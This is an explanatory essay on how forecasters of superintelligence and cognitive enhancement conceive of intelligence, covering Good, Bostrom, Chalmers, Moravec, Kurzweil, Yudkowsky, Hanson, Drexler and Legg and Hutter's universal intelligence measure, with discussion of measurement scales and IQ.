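# Conceptions of intelligence in forecasts of superintelligence and cognitive enhancement

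## What do forecasters mean by intelligence and superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than the best human minds. Since the 1960s, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have forecast that people will build one, probably as a machine. Writers on cognitive enhancement make related forecasts about how far genetic selection, drugs, devices or education could raise human mental ability. Anyone who expects a machine or an enhanced person to be "far more intelligent" than people are today assumes that minds can be ranked by intelligence, and usually that the gaps between them have a size.

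In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) openly and provisionally assumes that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system. His argument for superintelligence works only if intelligence is something real and one system can have more of it than another. Without both, he writes, the idea of a more-than-human intelligence makes no sense. He also sketches a version of the argument that doesn't need the assumption. Other forecasters have made the same assumption less openly.

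### Definitions by performance

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave a much-quoted definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition requires the machine to outperform every person at each of these activities, but it doesn't include a theory of intelligence. Designing machines is one of the activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

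By that point he was already writing about intelligence as something a machine can have a lot of, and two of his asides treat it the same way. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human attainments, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. And after reading that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, he joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. Whales can't keep books or design machines, so the joke only makes sense if intelligence is a quantity that increases with the number of neurons.

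The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, from social skills and general wisdom to creativity in science. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no single person can. Bostrom does not regard them as intellects, and they do much worse than one human brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

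Bostrom's later and better-known definition, in *Superintelligence* (2014), is an intellect that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is good only at chess. The book allows more room for groups than his earlier paper did. A collection of many smaller intellects can qualify if it vastly outperforms every present-day cognitive system across many general domains. Bostrom calls this collective superintelligence, and distinguishes it from speed superintelligence, a human-like mind running orders of magnitude faster, and quality superintelligence, a mind at least as fast as a human's and vastly smarter. He doubats that the three can be ranked by what they can do directly. A very fast mind suits tasks with many steps that must be done in order, while a collective suits work that can be divided into parts.

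Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a mind that only runs faster is no more intelligent than before. Bostrom estimates that a human brain copied into software and run at ten thousand times normal speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It would be a superintelligence by his definition but an ordinary intellect by Chalmers's.

*Superintelligent*, a reference entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky and co-editors last revised in 2016, follows the performance approach most strictly. It grades a machine separately in each domain, from subhuman through par-human, weakly superhuman and strongly superhuman to optimal, where no better performance is possible. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The second option covers domains like tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player cannot beat a careful human.

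Chalmers, by contrast, uses the word "intelligent" to define three levels of AI. The first, which he simply calls AI, is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He stipulates that only behaviour matters for these purposes, so a system could be AI++ whether or not it is conscious.

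### Levels and growth

Good and Bostrom define their terms by performance across many activities, but the forecasts that follow are mostly about levels. Bostrom pictures progress as a railway line. Human-level machine intelligence is one station, superhuman intelligence is the next stop a short way along the same track, and the train may well not slow down between them. Later in the book he draws a graph with "system capability" on the vertical axis, time on the horizontal axis and the human baseline as a level line across it. He also offers an equation for the growth of intelligence:

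dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it changes. O is the effort put into improving the system, and R is the system's resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. The equation represents each system's intelligence as a single number. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, Sebastian Benthall objects that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities and never defines intelligence in a way that would let anyone measure it. Benthall still finds the model useful for spelling out intuitions about self-improving machines, which seems a fair description of its role. Bostrom warns that his graph leaves out complications, and when he discusses what a superintelligence could do, he drops the single quantity and returns to a list of tasks, such as strategic planning, hacking and persuasion.

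### Scalars, profiles and dominance

A scalar is a quantity that one number expresses, such as mass. A scale will show which of any two objects is heavier, or that they weigh the same. An ability profile lists a separate score for each ability instead of a single total.

| | Vocabulary | Mental rotation | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 13 | 15 | 42 |
| Ben | 11 | 9 | 12 | 32 |
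| Chloe | 18 | 5 | 14 | 37 |

One test-taker is said to dominate another if they do at least as well on every test and better on at least one. If Ana beats Ben on every test, she dominates him, and her overall score will be higher however an examiner weights the tests, as long as every test has a positive weight.

Chloe neither dominates nor is dominated by either of the others. Her plain total falls between theirs, but counting vocabulary three times puts her above Ana, by 73 to 70, and counting mental rotation three times puts her below Ben, by 47 to 50. Her rank therefore depends on the weights someone chooses, and that choice presumably depends on what the total is for.

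Good's ultraintelligent machine far outperforms every human at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky's superintelligence does too, except where a tie is unavoidable. Forecasters can call such a machine more intelligent than people without believing that intelligence is a single quantity, because every reasonable way of combining scores across activities ranks the machine higher. Bostrom's "virtually all" is slightly looser, since people could still be better in a few domains.

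Dominance has two limitations. It ranks a pair only if one side scores at least as high as the other on every ability, so it can't rank a machine against a human when each is better at something, as with Chloe and Ana. It also depends on which abilities are listed. If the examiner adds a music test and Ben does better on it than Ana, she no longer dominates him, though neither of them has changed. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" doesn't specify the list. Benthall thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion needs only a short list of domains, those that bear on improving intelligence itself.

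### What kind of number?

Even if each mind has a single number, what the number means depends on the type of scale, and temperature is the standard illustration. A person who dips a hand into three bowls of water can rank them from coldest to warmest. This is an ordinal scale, which gives only rank. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees matches the step from 20 to 30. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, which have a different ratio. Ratios make sense only on a ratio scale, where zero means none of the quantity being measured. On the Kelvin scale, which is a ratio scale, water at 20°C is about 3.5 per cent hotter than water at 10°C, and doubling the temperature of the cooler water would take it to roughly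 293°C.

Chalmers's definitions of AI, AI+ and AI++ require different scales for measuring intelligence. AI and AI+ require only a ranking, since each is defined by whether one system at least matches or exceeds another. AI++ is defined by comparing the gap between mouse and human with the gap between human and machine, and the sizes of gaps can be compared only on an interval scale or better. Chalmers also considers defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times, which would require a ratio scale.

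Chalmers notes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. If four generations of machines score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, their progress looks explosive. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their progress looks steady. Both scales put the machines in the same order, so if the scores record only order, neither picture of the growth is more accurate than the other. Chalmers therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgments of intelligence. This is reasonable, although intuitions about minds far above the human range are likely to be weak.

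IQ is the most familiar number for intelligence, and it is based on ranks. In outline, a test publisher gives the test to a large sample that represents the population and ranks the people in each age group by raw score. The publisher then converts the ranks into numbers that form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A person who outscores half of their age group gets 100, one who outscores about 84 per cent gets 115, and one who outscores about 98 per cent gets 130. Because the conversion produces the bell shape, the shape is not evidence of how ability is distributed.

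This is why "twice the IQ" has no meaning. An IQ of 140 is double an IQ of 70 only because test publishers chose a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If they had chosen 500 and 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, and the ratio would be more than two and a half. The phrase did have a meaning in the early twentieth century, when testers divided a child's "mental age" by the child's age in years and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 200. On the modern scale, about one person in 77 billion would score 200, and the world has roughly eight billion people.

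When psychologists average IQ scores or compute correlations, they routinely treat IQ as an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts. This works well enough for many purposes, but the conversion from ranks to scores does not guarantee that the 15 points from 100 to 115 represent as much ability as the 15 points from 130 to 145.

Bostrom does not think that IQ can describe a superintelligence either. He imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, and says we would still not know what it could do. The AI might be a bundle of special-purpose tricks for answering test questions, with less general intelligence than a normal adult. That score is also more than 420 standard deviations above the mean, which no ranking of human beings could produce.

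### Enhancement, and two assumptions

Cognitive enhancement means raising human mental ability by genetic, pharmacological, technical or educational methods. It includes embryo selection, stimulant drugs, brain implants and, on a literal reading, ordinary schooling. Chalmers also includes placing a brain in a more sophisticated environment, so that the person and the surrounding technology together form an "extended mind". He measures human intelligence by present-day standards and classes people with non-biological parts in their cognitive systems as artificial, so a person with good enough implants would count as AI+. Most other writers would call the same person an enhanced human, but the difference is mainly in the label.

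Forecasts of superintelligence and cognitive enhancement tend to make two assumptions about intelligence. The first is that it is a single quantity, which every mind has more or less of. This is appealing partly because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold and summarise with a general factor, g. The second assumption is that a person's brain or a machine's program determines a fixed amount of intelligence. On this view, practice, tools and circumstances affect what the person or machine does with that amount, but only a change to the brain or program can raise it.

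Neither assumption implies the other. A single quantity can change, as body weight does with diet. Someone can also believe that abilities are fixed without believing that they form a single quantity, for example by thinking that people are born with separate, unalterable gifts for music, language and number.

The second assumption is easy to miss because forecasters seldom say which tools and information a mind may use when they assess its intelligence. The human baseline on Bostrom's graph is an adult with the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. Without a search engine and calculator, the same adult falls below that baseline with an unchanged brain, but is exactly as intelligent as before on the fixed-capacity view.

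## What models of the mind have superintelligence forecasts used?

Forecasters have needed a model of the mind to predict how or when someone might build a superintelligence, because a definition of superintelligence doesn't indicate either. Such a model explains what makes one mind more capable than another, and so what engineers would have to copy, enlarge or improve. Some of these models treat intelligence as a single quantity, and others are incompatible with that view.

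### The brain as a machine to improve on

Good spent most of his 1965 paper on a theory of memory and meaning, because he thought nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding more about human thought. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that fire together for about half a second and hold back rival groups. An assembly often represents a word or a familiar phrase. Good added the idea of "subassemblies", smaller groups of an assembly's neurons that stay active, typically for about ten seconds, after the assembly tires and breaks up. Together, these subassemblies help determine which assembly fires next.

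This could explain how some people recite hundreds of digits of pi. If the brain has one assembly for each digit, the current digit alone can't determine the next one, because each digit is followed by different digits in different places. But traces of the last six digits could determine it, as long as no run of six digits occurs twice in the memorised stretch. For example, the digit after 415926 is 5.

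Good treated the meaning of a statement, for a particular listener, as its effect on what the listener is likely to think next. For each possible next thought A, he compared two probabilities:

log [ P(A | told that the statement is true) / P(A | told that it is false) ]

A positive value means that hearing the statement favours thought A more than hearing its denial would. The values for all possible thoughts, given the listener's earlier thoughts and frame of mind, represent the statement's meaning. In the brain, the subassemblies left behind by the statement would represent it. Good thought the function of meaning was economy. If every proposition has a hundred possible wordings, a brain that stored links between wordings would need 10,000 links for each pair of propositions, while a brain that stored meanings would need one.

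Good based his forecast on the idea that a machine could work in the same way. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and to learn language as a child does, through positive and negative reinforcement. It could also keep a complete film of its experiences and use a conventional computer for exact calculations. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

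Good was wrong about the date, but his description of the machine fits today's leading AI systems fairly well. His step from human-level machines to ultraintelligent ones is weaker. The subassembly theory covers recall and association, but it does not imply that a bigger network would think far better than a person. Good also gives no argument for his guess that doubling the cost would be enough.

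### Intelligence as computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then used the falling price of computing to predict when such a computer would be cheap. He was trying to avoid relying on a theory of thought. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, because engineers had written programs that did something similar. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

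Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue had the equivalent of about a thirtieth of that power, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. He had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

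Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave a candid history of his own forecasts:

| Period | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | About ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

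The estimate rose a hundredfold and the predicted date moved back by more than forty years, partly because the huge government project never happened. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed new ideas, about "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" worth. Moravec blamed the computers available to AI researchers, which stayed at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. He rated that as barely the power of an insect.

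His model does allow for uneven abilities. He pictured human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power is a flood that slowly rises to the same level everywhere, so machines overtake people at the lowland skills first and at those on the peaks last.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method to reach a more dramatic conclusion. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast a "Singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, in about 2045. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ computations per second, so all living human brains, taken as ten billion, perform about 10²⁶. He expected that by the early 2030s the world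 would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing and each $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second. A single year's new hardware would then match all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's new hardware would have a billion times the power of all human brains.

Kurzweil explained the growth with a simple model, which he set out in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Computing power V is proportional to the world's accumulated knowledge W about building computers, and knowledge in turn accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

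V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Together these make V grow exponentially at the rate ab. Like Bostrom's growth equation, the model relies on a single number, but this one has a unit.

AI Impacts could not see why Kurzweil's transformation should wait until hardware is a billion times more powerful than humanity, since he expected hardware to match humanity more than a decade earlier. Kurzweil also accepted that hardware would not be enough without software, which he expected scientists to develop by reverse engineering the brain. He predicted that this would happen in time for computers to pass as human in conversation by 2029, but he never compared the pace of that work with the pace of hardware improvement.

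The hardware forecasts have held up well. Grace (2015), also at AI Impacts, found prices fairly consistent with Moravec's extrapolation. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity is Nearer*, calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and kept 2045 as his date. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. For arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, that is about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000. This exceeds Moravec's figure for the brain but is only about a sixtieth of Kurzweil's. The comparison favours the chips, since it uses their peak speeds and counts only the price of the chip. The chips also cost far more than $1,000 each.

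The brain side of the comparison is much less certain. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) objected that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates movement and signals when something expected is missing. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave these little weight, and preferred to estimate the computation needed to model the signals between neurons. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10²¹. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸.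 Epoch AI finds that computing performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. At that rate, a budget that buys enough computing for the lowest estimate would take about ninety years to buy enough for the highest.

Computing power alone also does not produce ability. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku was about 400 times as fast as Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, but nobody knew how to program it to do what a brain does. Chalmers concluded in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to dates. I think later events support Moravec more than this suggests. As Carlsmith points out, training a system turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. Cheaper hardware therefore also helped produce software, although training needs far more computation than Moravec estimated for running a finished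 mind.

Kurzweil goes further than Moravec by converting computing power directly into intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, quotes his claim that people will multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045. Nobody has shown that a billion times the computing power makes a mind a billion times as intelligent, or explained what being a billion times as intelligent would mean. The same account notes that in 2010 Kurzweil put the accuracy of his own forecasts at 86 per cent, and that some independent estimates are much lower.

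### Copying a brain

Someone who can copy a brain in enough detail may not need to know what intelligence is. Chalmers sets out the emulation argument in four steps, where emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
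4. So there will be AI before long, unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it.

"Before long" means within centuries. The argument for the first step is that every organ, including the brain, seems to consist of parts that follow physical laws. The second step assumes that computers can simulate physical processes to any degree of accuracy and that biology will keep advancing. The third follows almost by definition, since Chalmers counts a system as intelligent if it behaves intelligently.

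Philosophers have disputed every step of the emulation argument. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, to argue that no computer can match human reasoning, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that brains don't work by following rules. Chalmers replies that the emulation doesn't have to be an ordinary computer, because if the brain uses unusual physical processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect imitation might still have no mind, but a forecast about behaviour doesn't depend on whether it has one. Chalmers takes most seriously the objection that something non-physical, perhaps consciousness, affects what the brain does and can't be copied, though he sees little evidence for it.

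How soon emulation could happen depends on how much of the brain's detail matters. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation, as reported by AI Impacts, gives estimates of 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ operations per second. The lowest covers only the pattern of neurons' spikes, the middle one adds their detailed electrical behaviour, and the highest adds their chemistry. At Epoch AI's prices for the end of 2025, and using 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would cost roughly $11 million, $110 billion or $110 trillion. Scanning may be the harder problem. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but for decades nobody could turn the diagram into a faithful simulation of the worm, partly because it doesn't show the strengths of the connections.

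Chalmers himself points out a more basic weakness of emulation as a route to superintelligence. Most methods of making AI are extendible, meaning that improving the method produces a more intelligent system. For example, a better learning algorithm learns more. But beyond a certain point, improving a brain emulation only makes it a more accurate copy of the same person. To get further, engineers would have to run the copy faster, run many copies or modify it. The first two need no theory of intelligence, but a useful modification probably does.

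### Intelligence as optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered a more abstract model in a series of 2008 blog posts. He defined an optimiser as anything that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high in its preferences. He measured its power by the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved, with a smaller fraction meaning more power. Suppose a box of parts can be assembled in 1,024 ways, only one of which makes a working radio. Someone who wants a radio and builds it has achieved a one-in-1,024 outcome, which is 10 bits of optimisation because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If four of the arrangements worked equally well, building one of them would count for 8 bits.

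Yudkowsky defines intelligence as *efficient cross-domain* optimisation, which means hitting small targets with limited time and resources, in many different fields. Optimisation power alone isn't enough on this account, since natural selection produced the eye but took an enormous number of generations. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who watches both can learn to build either. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had put a related idea into a formula in 2007, which scores an agent's performance across all computable environments.

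This definition doesn't refer to brains, so it gives no reason to expect progress to slow down at the human level. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a scale of intelligence long enough to include a mouse and a chimpanzee. On it, the "village idiot" and Einstein are practically the same point, though people tend to imagine them at opposite ends. He argues that sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so complicated mental machinery can only evolve if nearly everyone has all the parts. Einstein and the idiot therefore have brains of almost the same design. An AI that improved steadily along this scale might look stupid for years and then pass the whole human range very quickly.

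The distances in the picture depend on what the line measures. If it measures contributions to physics, the mouse, the chimpanzee and the idiot are all at zero and Einstein is far from them. Chess also fits the picture badly. Moravec shows computer chess ratings rising from 800, a beginner's level, in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Machines therefore took about forty years to cross the human range, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold.

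Yudkowsky can reply that the line measures differences in design. The physics example would then support him, because it would mean that a tiny change in a brain can separate someone who contributes nothing from someone who transforms the subject. But how fast AI crosses the human range would then depend on how hard such changes are to find, which the picture doesn't show. Measuring intelligence in bits doesn't resolve this either, because for a real task, such as running a company, nobody can list the possible outcomes, and the score changes with how finely one divides them.

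### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence sort these ideas by what there would be more of. Speed superintelligence needs no notion of better thinking, only an ordinary mind and faster hardware. Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at around two billion cycles a second. Chalmers traces the resulting forecast, the "speed explosion", to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

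2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, and later marked the essay obsolete. The calculation assumes that designing chips is all thinking, when experiments and factories take their own time however fast the designers think. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had another doubt about speed in 1993. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

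Collective superintelligence needs more minds and a good way of organising them. Bostrom thinks present-day humanity comes close to being a collective superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, although individual brains have changed little since then. Software makes this kind of superintelligence easy to forecast, because anyone who has one capable program can copy it. The limit is coordination, which takes up much of a large group's effort.

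Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, only quality superintelligence depends on a notion of better thinking, rather than more of the same thinking. Bostrom offers no measure of quality and explains it by analogy. An elephant has a large brain but no complex language, and some people with normal hearing and reasoning can't recognise a tune. If a brain can lack a whole capacity, there may be capacities that every human brain lacks. This is a reasonable argument that better minds are possible, but it gives no way to estimate how much better they could be or how hard they would be to make. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Fast or numerous researchers of ordinary quality would then be enough to start with, provided they can find the improvements at all.

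### Models without a single thinker

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a small team with a few deep insights might build a program that improved itself until it outclassed the rest of the world. Hanson thought that a capable mind is mostly a vast stock of facts, habits and special-purpose modules, none of which matters very much by itself, and he doubted that it has a core that a few insights could capture. He drew on the experience of Douglas Lenat, who spent decades on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Hanson concluded from it that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

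If ability is mostly content, progress comes in many small pieces from many groups, which can sell their improvements or copy each other's, much as firms do now. Hanson therefore expected no single project to leave the others far behind. But judging by the earlier jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, he thought the world economy might one day double in weeks or months, and he regarded brain emulations as a likely cause.

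Later evidence has supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and about five million games against itself, without studying human games, and quickly surpassed earlier programs that had studied them. This seems to count against the view that ability is slowly accumulated content, although Go is a narrow field with a perfect simulator. Language models also use fairly simple and general learning methods, as Yudkowsky might have expected, and have been far more successful than Cyc. But they became capable by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies have built models of similar strength, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

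Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI could reach a superintelligent level but rejects the idea that it must take the form of a superintelligent being. In a 2019 report, he described a growing range of AI services that each do bounded tasks, including some in AI research. His *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* explains the underlying view of the mind, which separates the ability to learn, for which we call children intelligent, from the ability to do things, for which we call adults intelligent. People normally have both, though amnesia can leave a skilled adult unable to form new memories. AI developers can separate the two by training a system, testing it, and then deploying a version that no longer learns. Drexler therefore describes AI as a pool of resources that people can copy, combine and direct. He sees improvement as a set of research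 tasks that AI increasingly performs, with no "self" that has to improve itself.

This forecast depends on Drexler's claim that autonomous agents add surprisingly little value because other ways of organising AI are equally capable and easier to manage. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that a system that chooses its own actions will beat one that waits for instructions, because it can also choose what to compute and what to learn from. AI companies have since put much effort into agents, so Drexler's claim looks doubtful, at least commercially. His separation of learning from doing doesn't depend on that claim, and it describes how most companies deploy their models.

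In a 2012 reply to Chalmers, Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Free University of Brussels, argued that intelligence comes from a continual exchange between a mind, its body and its surroundings, and isn't inside the brain or program. In his view, an emulated brain with no body or world would be a brain in a vat, unable to do much, and making it faster wouldn't help because the world would still respond at its usual pace. He expects superhuman intelligence to come from people, computers and the internet as they grow into a "global brain". François Chollet, an AI researcher, similarly argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is situated in an environment.

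Language models are a problem for Heylighen's argument because they can do a wide range of intellectual work even though they have no bodies and learned mostly from text. He could fairly answer that people with bodies wrote the text, and that models become more useful when they can search, run programs and see the results. But if an internet connection and a few tools count as a body, a machine can meet his requirement much more easily. His argument then gives little reason to doubt that a machine could become superintelligent, but it still gives reason to doubt that it could do so in isolation.

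### The view from the laboratories

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (unrelated to the critical account of Kurzweil with the same title). He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It would have no body but could use a computer and direct laboratory equipment. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

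Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is mainly Bostrom's collective superintelligence, with some speed added. Each citizen is about as capable as the best people are now, so the forecast hardly depends on a notion of better-than-human thinking. The supply of chips determines the number of citizens, as it would for Moravec. Amodei also shares part of Heylighen's doubt. He expects slow experiments, missing data and human institutions to hold the geniuses back, so he forecasts that they will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten years rather than a few days. The comparison with a country may still overstate what the models could do because, unlike a million scientists with different training, a million copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots.

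Sam Altman of OpenAI has stayed closer to the computing-power model, writing in 2025 that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Kurzweil treats a billionfold increase in computing as a billionfold increase in intelligence, but under Altman's rule it adds only nine equal steps, one for each factor of ten. Altman gives no unit for these steps, so nobody can use the rule to calculate how many separate a good human scientist from a superintelligence.

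## Can one number measure the intelligence of any agent?

Any scale that ranks both scientists and superintelligences has to apply to very different kinds of mind. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define one that covers every possible agent, from a program that acts at random to the best agent that is mathematically possible. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and expressed this definition as a formula.

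### The formula

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, then sees the coins and earns a reward if it was right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, but an agent that keeps count can discover that the coins are biased and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, test or task fits this pattern. They define an agent's universal intelligence as

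Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E, and:

- π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

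The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because the set of environments, E, is infinite. They gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, so it supports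 these weights only if agents are also more likely to meet simple environments than complex ones.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To know K(μ), one has to check what every shorter program does, to be certain that none of them describes the environment. Some programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter therefore present Υ as a definition rather than a test. They suggest approximating it by trying an agent in a large sample of environments, and Legg and Veness worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

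Some agents can be ranked without calculating their scores. Legg and Hutter argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess, and the measure gives little weight to an environment that complex. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would come on the scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing human sensory information, and they suggest that people might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms.

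### How weights affect the ranking

As with the three test-takers earlier, the order of these agents depends partly on the weights.

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

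A beats B if the first environment has more than half of the total weight, and loses to B if it has less. C dominates both, so it ranks first whatever the weights are.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the weights depend on the lengths of programs. These lengths depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to each program, because the new machine can run a program that imitates the old one. However, 20 extra bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accept that a change of machine can reorder agents, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines are simple.

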